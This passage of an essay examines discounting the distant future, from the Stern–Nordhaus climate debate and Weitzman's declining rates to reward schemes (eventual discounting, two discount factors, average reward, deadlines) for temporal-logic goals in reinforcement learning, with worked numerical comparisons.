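The absurdity comes partly from assuming that anyone could foresee such a small, permanent effect two centuries in advance. High discount rates lead to conclusions that seem at least as absurd. At a constant 3 per cent, it would be right to save one person today at the expense of two million people in 500 years.

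Nordhaus also objects that a low rate makes present decisions too sensitive to remote possibilities. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the wrinkle exists. At conventional rates, he calculates, removing the risk is worth 0.0002 per cent of current income if the damage would start in 2200, and 0.0000003 per cent if it would start in 2400. At the Review's rate it is worth almost 2 per cent in both cases. He imagines governments starting wars now because of weapons that another country might acquire a century later. This warning about acting on speculative forecasts is serious, but a planner can heed it by giving such forecasts low probabilities and counting the harm that the war would do, without giving less weight to the victims of a later disaster.

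His third objection is that a low rate requires too much sacrifice from people now. If governments applied the Review's assumptions to the whole economy, saving would almost double and world consumption would fall by about 14 per cent, for the benefit of people who the Review projects will be far richer. Ramsey had noticed the same problem. By his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

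A higher α reduces the sacrifice without giving later people's welfare less weight. It makes later money count for less because the people who receive it will be richer. In Nordhaus's model, the best carbon price for 2005 is $17 a ton with his usual assumptions and $159 with a pure rate of 0.1 per cent. If he keeps the 0.1 per cent rate but raises α from 1 to 2.25, so that the model again matches observed returns on capital, the price falls to about $20.

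That argument does not apply to the worst catastrophes. If a catastrophe leaves later people poorer than we are, an extra pound is worth more to them than to us, so the growth term lowers the discount rate instead of raising it. If nobody survives, the loss is everything later people would have had, rather than a small sum taken from rich people. The value of preventing extinction therefore depends much more directly on the pure rate than the price of carbon does.

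Observed interest rates can't determine how much a distant catastrophe should count either. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, identify market prices and intertemporal ethics as the two dominant approaches to choosing a social discount rate. Market prices are informative about ordinary investments, because a society that puts money into factories or research instead of emission cuts can use the proceeds to compensate people later, but after an extinction there is nobody to compensate. Economists also calculate market rates entirely from trades made by people alive now, so those rates reflect how people weigh their own later years, and perhaps their children's, more than how they ought to weigh the lives of strangers in 500 years.

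Governments have not settled on an answer either. According to the Cato Institute, the official US estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fell to $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term, and the Biden administration raised it to $190. Much of the difference came from the choice of discount rate.

### Averaging over uncertain rates

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that planners who don't know the right rate should use the lowest possible one for the far future, not the average of the plausible ones. He was writing about the return on capital, which nobody can predict centuries ahead.

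Suppose the return will be either 1 per cent forever or 3 per cent forever, with equal probability. £1 in 500 years is then worth either £0.0069 or £0.0000004 today, an average of £0.0035. If the return were known to be 2 per cent, the value would be £0.00005, which is 69 times lower. The single rate that gives the same value as the average is 1.57 per cent for a delay of 100 years and 1.14 per cent for 500, and it approaches 1 per cent as the delay grows, because the 3 per cent case adds almost nothing to the average over long delays.

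The same mathematics applies to an agent that faces a constant but unknown risk that the run will end. A planner who restarts the falling schedule every year can likewise become time-inconsistent.

Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, objects that Weitzman's argument arbitrarily assumes that one should invest in any project whose expected present value is positive. A planner could instead ask what £1 invested today will be worth in 500 years. It will be worth £145 at 1 per cent and £2.6 million at 3 per cent, and the average of £1.3 million is equivalent to a single rate of 2.86 per cent. Under the same uncertainty, the planner's rate therefore moves towards the lowest possible rate when averaging present values and towards the highest when averaging future values. Gollier therefore uses a model of a risk-averse population, in which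 the value of an extra pound depends on how well off people turn out to be.

Weitzman later applied the averaging to opinions in *Gamma Discounting* (2001). He surveyed 2,160 economists and found that even if each of them believed in a constant rate, the spread of their answers implied a social rate that declines significantly over time. *Discounting Disentangled* gives the range of those answers as −3 to 27 per cent and notes that Weitzman did not ask for the reasons behind them.

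The missing reasons affect what the average means. If economists disagree because they forecast different returns on capital, averaging their answers is a way of handling uncertainty. If they disagree about how much later people matter, averaging is more like a vote in which the respondents with the lowest rates almost entirely determine the weight given to the far future. Taken literally, a single answer of −3 per cent among 2,160 would give an event in 500 years about 1,900 times the weight of an event today. Weitzman avoided this by using a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that allows only positive rates.

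### A future that may not arrive

The Stern Review's rate of 0.1 per cent a year reflects the chance of human extinction, not a preference for earlier welfare. At that rate, there is a 39 per cent chance that nobody will be alive in 500 years to suffer a harm, so a harm at that distance gets a weight of 0.61. This is the random ending described earlier, with humanity in place of the robot. Because the rate is a factual estimate, evidence can correct it. Nordhaus complains that the Review only vaguely justifies its figure, which implies a nearly 10 per cent chance of extinction per century.

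An agent that discounts the future by a fixed survival rate will misjudge actions that change the chance of survival. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity can expect another 1,000 years on average. A policy that halves the risk raises this to 2,000. But a planner who always weights year t by 0.999ᵗ will give the policy no credit for the additional thousand years, because those weights assume the risk is still 0.1 per cent.

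The risk therefore belongs in the model of the environment, where actions can affect it. The planner must then remove it from the discount factor, or the risk counts twice and the expected future shrinks from 1,000 years to about 500. Halving the risk in the model would then add only 167 years to the planner's total instead of 1,000. An engineer makes the same mistake by interpreting γ as the chance that a robot survives each step and also modelling the accidents that could destroy it.

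If the model already includes every way the future could fail to arrive, only a pure preference for earlier welfare or the need for a computable value can justify further discounting. The need for a computable value does not favour any particular rate. Annual rates of 3, 0.1 and 0.001 per cent all make the value approximable, but the weight of a single event falls below 0.01 after 156 years at the first rate, about 4,600 at the second and about 460,000 at the third. A disaster in 500 years would have a weight of 0.0000004, 0.61 or 0.995 respectively. A designer who chooses 3 per cent to reduce the computation needed for planning takes a side in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus without considering the arguments.

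Economists have a related technical reason for discounting. Nordhaus mentions in a footnote that without it, the sum of welfare over an infinite future may not converge. Ramsey had avoided this problem in 1928 by assuming a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and minimizing the total shortfall from it. If a society approaches Bliss quickly enough, the total shortfall is finite even though total enjoyment is infinite.

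Ramsey had to assume that no misfortune would destroy what the society had saved, and he named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had left out. A catastrophe that ended all enjoyment would make the shortfall infinite whether it came in ten years or ten thousand, so his undiscounted measure could not rank the later catastrophe as better than the earlier one.

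## Which distortions can be avoided

An objective that a prefix can settle to within a small error has to neglect the distant future. Suppose the first H steps of a trajectory fix its value to within ε, so that some number v satisfies |κ(w) − v| ≤ ε for every continuation w. Then for any two continuations w and w′

|κ(w) − κ(w′)| ≤ |κ(w) − v| + |v − κ(w′)| ≤ 2ε

If one continuation of the same first H steps is endless success and another is a catastrophe at step H + 1, their scores still differ by at most 2ε. This bound holds for any choice of weights, penalties or logic, because it follows from the definition of approximability alone.

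A designer can avoid both impatience before step H and time inconsistency, since neither follows from the definition. A deadline gives every arrival up to step H the same score, and an agent that counts its weights from a fixed date keeps to its plan. In an approximable version of F *goal*, the score must fall towards that of never arriving as arrival gets later, but the designer can choose where it falls and how steeply. For example, the score could be 1 for any arrival up to step 1,000 and then drop by 0.001 per step, reaching 0 at step 2,000. The agent then gains nothing by arriving before step 1,000 and faces no sudden drop in score afterwards. A certain arrival at step 1,001 scores 0.999, so the agent would not exchange it for a one-in-a-hundred chance of arriving by step 1,000.

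Arrivals after step 2,000 still don't count. The designer can make this cutoff as late as they like, but an observer then has to watch for longer and a learner needs more samples.

### Infinite streams of welfare

Economists ran into the same limit when they tried to rank infinite utility streams, which list the welfare of each generation in turn. Their results depend on how they define closeness between streams. On one definition, two streams are close if they nearly agree over a long initial stretch, however much they differ later. A ranking that is continuous in this sense neglects the tail, for the reason just given.

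Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no such ranking can both treat all dates equally and count every benefit. If dates count equally, a stream whose only benefit is 1 at date 1 is exactly as good as a stream whose only benefit is 1 at date t, for every t. As t grows, the second stream approaches the empty stream, which has no benefits. By continuity, the first stream is therefore no better than the empty stream, so a benefit at date 1 is worth nothing.

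On a stricter definition, two streams are close only if the gap between them is small at every date, including remote ones. A ranking can be continuous in this sense without neglecting the tail. For example, ranking streams by their lowest welfare level is continuous, and the result can depend on any date. But this ranking ignores benefits to anyone above the lowest level, and Diamond's impossibility also holds under the stricter definition.

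Tjalling Koopmans used the stricter definition in 1960, so the impatience he derived comes from his other assumptions. The most important is stationarity, which requires that if two streams begin with the same entry, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which stream is better. A fixed deadline avoids impatience before step H by violating stationarity, since the move can bring an event from step H + 1 inside the deadline.

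Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis asked in 1981 which definitions of closeness make every continuous ranking myopic. They called a ranking myopic if the lower-ranked of two streams stays lower after any bounded gain that starts late enough. The definition based on initial stretches has this effect, because the later a gain starts, the closer the new stream is to the original. The stricter definition does not, because a ranking by long-run average welfare is continuous under it, yet a permanent gain can reverse that ranking no matter how late it starts.

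### A separate term for the limit

Graciela Chichilnisky proposed in 1996 that neither the present nor the distant future should decide the ranking alone. Her criterion adds a term for the limit to a discounted sum. In a simple version, with rewards that settle down to a limit, it is

W = θ(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + (1 − θ) × (limit of rₜ)

where θ lies between 0 and 1. A catastrophe that ends a constant reward of 1 now reduces the score by at least 1 − θ, however late it comes. With θ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 1,000 costs 0.10, compared with 0.00004 without the limit term.

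The protection reduces approximability by an equal amount. No prefix gives any information about the limit, so after any number of steps the possible scores still span a range of at least 1 − θ. For example, if a designer makes the distant future count for a tenth of the score, a tenth of the score stays unknown however many steps are observed.

There may also be no best policy. Suppose a factory earns 0.9 a day and can close for 100 days to refit, after which it earns 1 a day forever. With θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, refitting after T days scores

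0.95 − 0.267 × 0.99ᵀ

and never refitting scores 0.90. Each day of delay raises the score a little, but endless delay loses the benefit of the refit. An agent that compares refitting today with refitting tomorrow always chooses tomorrow.

### Frequent success or sure success

Other repairs change the way a goal earns reward. They matter most for goals that must recur forever, such as G F *check*, where the obvious scheme gives a reward of 1 for each check. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example in which this fails. Action A leads to a loop with a check at every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop with a check at every step, and otherwise to a dead end with no checks. The discounted values are

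A: 1/(1 − γ²)  B: α/(1 − γ)

and B is better whenever α > 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.5025, so the agent accepts an almost even chance of complete failure in order to check twice as often. The paper gives the threshold as one half for every γ, but by its own formula that is only the limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds.

For F *goal* in a given finite MDP, every γ close enough to 1 preserves the highest probability of success. With a reward for each check, however, raising γ makes the agent willing to gamble at a lower chance of success.

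### Discounting only at successes

Voloshin and colleagues start from the automaton that tracks progress towards a goal. A trajectory meets the goal exactly when it visits the automaton's accepting states infinitely often. For F G *up*, the agent decides when to declare that the pendulum will stay up from now on. The declaration moves the automaton into an accepting state, where it remains while the pendulum is up. If the pendulum then falls even once, the automaton moves to a state it can never leave.

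Their method, eventual discounting, gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and multiplies later rewards by γ only at those visits. The steps in between cost nothing. A trajectory with N visits earns 1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the score

1 − γᴺ

This is 1 if the visits never end. Action A scores 1 and action B scores α, so the agent chooses A, the sure route, for every α below 1.

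The remaining error comes from trajectories that make many visits and then fail. They should score 0 but score 1 − γᴺ, which is at most N log(1/γ). For each policy, take the average number of visits on its failing trajectories, and let sup O be the upper limit of this number over all policies. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the best score has a probability of success at most

2 × log(1/γ) × sup O

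below the highest possible. The factor of 2 is unnecessary. The score never understates a policy's probability of success, so only the chosen policy's overstatement matters. If sup O is 10, their bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.9999.

In a finite MDP, sup O is finite if the agent chooses actions based on the current state of the environment and the automaton, but its size depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot checks at every step and has a 0.001 chance of breaking down permanently after each check. It is certain to fail the goal eventually, after 1,000 checks on average. At γ = 0.99 it still scores 0.91, more than a policy with a 90 per cent chance of checking forever. Raising γ to 0.9999 reduces this robot's score to 0.09, but a robot that breaks down once in 100,000 checks would then score 0.91. With infinitely many policies, sup O can be infinite, and Voloshin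 and colleagues describe the resulting bad policies as indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe".

Free waiting also brings back two problems that ordinary discounting solves. If every step from arrival onwards counts as a visit, each trajectory has its original F *goal* score again, so no prefix without the flag determines the score. The second problem is that an agent that can succeed at any time can again put off success forever.

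Both versions compared in the paper's experiments use the discounting rule, so the experiments don't test it. One version also reuses each experience, relabelling it as if the automaton had been in each of its other states. This made learning faster in two grid worlds and a continuous plane, but not clearly in a driving simulator. Each training run had a maximum length, so the learner never experienced a wait longer than that.

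### Random endings and two discount factors

In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues reach the same objective by ending runs at random. Each accepting step ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and this ending counts as success. A trajectory with N accepting steps therefore succeeds with probability 1 − ζᴺ, which is its score under eventual discounting with γ = ζ. Here the run can end only when the agent makes progress, whereas ordinary discounting is equivalent to a run that may end at any step.

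They also derive two versions with more frequent rewards. One gives a reward of 1 at every accepting step until the run ends. The other has no random ending and makes each reward ζ times the previous one. In both, the expected total reward is the random-ending version's success probability divided by 1 − ζ, so all three versions rank policies identically. For any finite MDP, once ζ exceeds some threshold, the best policy is also best for the original goal. Alur and colleagues point out that this threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so a learner cannot calculate it. In practice, users pick a large default value for ζ.

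Hahn and colleagues tested the schemes with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. Without ordinary discounting, the estimates can go wrong. In one example, an agent can either wait or take an action that has a substantial risk of leading to a dead end. A run of lucky trials raises the estimate for acting, and also the estimate for waiting, because an agent that waits can still act later. If further trials of the action go worse, the estimate for waiting stays high because nothing penalizes waiting.

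They therefore added an ordinary γ of 0.99999 to every run. An event's weight then takes about 460,000 steps to fall below 0.01, so a preference for speed remains but is too weak to matter in small test problems.

Over 200,000 runs on 11 tasks, the random endings and the shrinking rewards performed about equally well. Giving a constant reward until a random ending led Q-learning to overestimate values by up to 3.5 times. One task again posed a choice between frequent and sure success, with α = 0.9. There, a plain reward of 1 per accepting step led to the sure policy, although the risky one earns more reward. Hahn and colleagues infer that the learning had not converged. Good behaviour in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

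In the scheme by Bozkurt and others, which discounts by γ₁ at accepting states and by γ₂ everywhere else, the sure loop with a check at every second step is worth

(1 − γ₁) / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

If both factors are 0.99, the threshold is 0.5025, as under ordinary discounting. If γ₂ is 0.9999 instead, the threshold is 0.990, so the agent gambles only when the risky loop has more than a 99 per cent chance of working. The guarantee for this scheme requires γ₂ to approach 1 much faster than γ₁ does. Hahn and colleagues explain the two factors as a combination of their shrinking rewards and an ordinary discount, with γ₁ = ζγ₂. In their account, ζ makes the agent favour the right policies and γ₂ makes the learning converge.

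Because both factors are below 1, a finite prefix is again enough to approximate the value. With γ₂ = 0.9999, about 46,000 steps bring the error down to 0.01. But long waits between checks again lower the value. If the loop that is sure to succeed contains a check only once in 101 steps, it is worth 0.504, and the agent will give it up for a gamble with little more than an even chance of success.

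The table compares three policies for G F *check*, with scores scaled so that checking at every step forever is worth 1. The doomed robot has a 0.001 chance of breaking down after each check.

| Objective | Sure, a check every second step | 90% chance of a check at every step, otherwise none | Doomed robot, a check at every step until it breaks | Can a prefix settle the value to within any error? |
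|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of meeting the goal | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | no |
| Ordinary discounting, γ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | yes |
| Eventual discounting, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | no |
| Eventual discounting, γ = 0.9999 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | no |
| Two factors, 0.99 and 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 | yes |
| Long-run average | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | no |

### Average reward

No finite stretch of rewards affects the long-run average, so the doomed robot correctly scores 0. The average still ranks the gamble above the sure loop because it measures how often the checks happen. Alur and colleagues prove that a reward machine cannot fix this if it reads only whether a check has happened and is the same for all environments.

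1. A reward machine has finitely many states, so under endless checks it settles into one of finitely many cycles, and the same is true when there are no checks at all.
2. Every cycle with constant checks must have a higher average reward than every cycle without checks. Otherwise the agent would choose wrongly in an environment that offers both. Since there are finitely many cycles, some margin m separates the two groups.
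3. Now let the checks recur so rarely that the average reward is at most m/2 above that of a cycle without checks. This trajectory meets the goal, but its average is at least m/2 below that of constant checks.
4. Offer the agent a choice between these rare checks for certain and constant checks with a probability just below 1. The average favours the gamble.

They leave open whether a machine built for a particular set of states could do better.

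The random endings change the environment as well as the reward, so this proof doesn't cover them. A learner usually finds only a nearly optimal policy, so a useful conversion should turn nearly optimal policies for the reward into nearly optimal policies for the goal. Alur and colleagues also prove that, for goals of staying safe, no conversion to discounted reward does this in every environment, even if it modifies the environment, as long as each step in the modified environment takes at most one step in the real one. The obstacle is that safety goals are sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, while discounted values are not.

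*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) makes average reward work by restricting both the environment and the goal. The environment must be communicating, which means that some policy can reach any state from any other. The goal must be an absolute liveness goal, which means that a trajectory that meets it still meets it after any finite history is added in front. F *goal*, G F *check* and F G *up* all qualify, but "never step on water" does not. Under these two assumptions the agent can recover from every mistake, so the highest probability of success is either 0 or 1, and frequent success no longer conflicts with sure success.

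These assumptions make some goals easy to meet. In a finite communicating environment, an agent that picks actions at random visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. It therefore meets F *goal* and G F *check* without learning, provided some state contains the flag or the check. The method is more useful for goals such as F G *up*, which random actions would generally fail.

Average-reward learning also needs an automaton without traps, which is not guaranteed. Suppose a robot should eventually settle in one of two rooms for good. The robot can walk between the rooms, but the automaton may commit to one with no way to switch. Kazemi and colleagues let the agent restart the automaton in exchange for a penalty. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each accepting step, and the penalty stops it from repeatedly committing to a room, collecting these rewards for a while, and then restarting.

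If every policy that keeps restarting does so in at least a fraction p of its steps, a penalty above 1/p makes the average reward of such a policy negative, while a policy that eventually stops restarting averages at least 0. With p = 1/150, the penalty has to exceed 150. This fraction depends on the unknown environment, so the designer again has to set a parameter without the information that determines it. In the experiments on single goals, the authors tuned the penalty by hand, and it ranged from 1 to 150.

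The proof covers agents whose choices depend only on the current state of the environment and the automaton. An agent with unlimited memory could stay in a room for one step, restart, stay for two steps, restart, stay for three, and so on. Although this agent never settles, its penalties become so rare that its average equals that of an agent that settles permanently.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the schemes by Hahn and by Bozkurt in ten environments, without ever returning the agent to its starting state. They tried 200 random settings for each method in each environment, training for 10 million steps per setting. In every environment, some settings of their method produced a policy with success probability 1, while the older schemes had no successful setting in many of the environments. When they allowed regular returns to the start for the older schemes, all three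 methods learned optimal policies, and none was consistently the fastest. Their method differs from the older ones both in averaging and in letting the agent restart the automaton, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Since the older schemes succeeded with regular returns to the start, traps in the automaton are a more likely cause of their failures than discounting.

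Average reward also removes any incentive to act quickly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must visit a station repeatedly but earns 1 for each step it stays away. Staying away for k rewarded steps between visits gives an average of k/(k + 2). If the waits grow without limit, the average tends to 1 and the agent still visits the station infinitely often. No finite prefix of a run determines its long-run average either, so the paper proves that learning converges but not how many samples it takes.

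The requirement that every mistake be reversible also excludes permanent catastrophes, for which neglect of the tail is most serious.

### A deadline justified by known rates

Knowledge of the environment can make a deadline almost harmless. Suppose the designer knows that a robot searching for the flag has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding it at every step, whatever has happened before. The probability that it is still searching after 1,000 steps is at most

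0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043

The designer can then replace F *goal* with "reach the flag within 1,000 steps". The best policy for this deadline succeeds within 1,000 steps at least as often as the search does, so its probability of success is at least 0.99995. The designer needs to know the rate only for the search, because any policy that meets the deadline also meets the original goal.

Discounting at a similar time scale doesn't preserve the goal this way. Suppose the robot can also take the short, risky route from the earlier example, which succeeds with probability 0.9. With the deadline, the search scores at least 0.99995 and the short route 0.9, so the robot searches. With γ = 0.99 and exactly a 1 per cent chance of success per step, the search scores 0.50 and the short route 0.89, so the robot takes the short route and fails one time in ten.

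With the deadline, nothing after step 1,000 counts. This is unavoidable for the reason given at the start of this section, but it does almost no harm here because the search has almost always succeeded by then.

For a safety goal, the designer needs to know how quickly the outcome becomes certain. Suppose the robot's goal is to stay dry forever, and under every policy it has at least a 1 per cent chance per step of either touching water or entering a dry building it can never leave. Checking only the first 1,000 steps then overstates any policy's probability of success by at most 0.000043. If the robot can remain beside the water indefinitely, there is no such minimum chance, and it may stay dry for 1,000 steps even though it is certain to fall in later.

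Misjudging the rate can bring the distortion back. If the true chance of finding the flag is 0.01 per cent per step, the search has less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 steps, so the robot takes the risky route instead. A deadline of about 100,500 steps would restore the original guarantee. If the designer is unsure of the rate, assuming a low one is safer because an overestimate can make the robot give up a certain success, whereas an underestimate makes planning and learning take longer.
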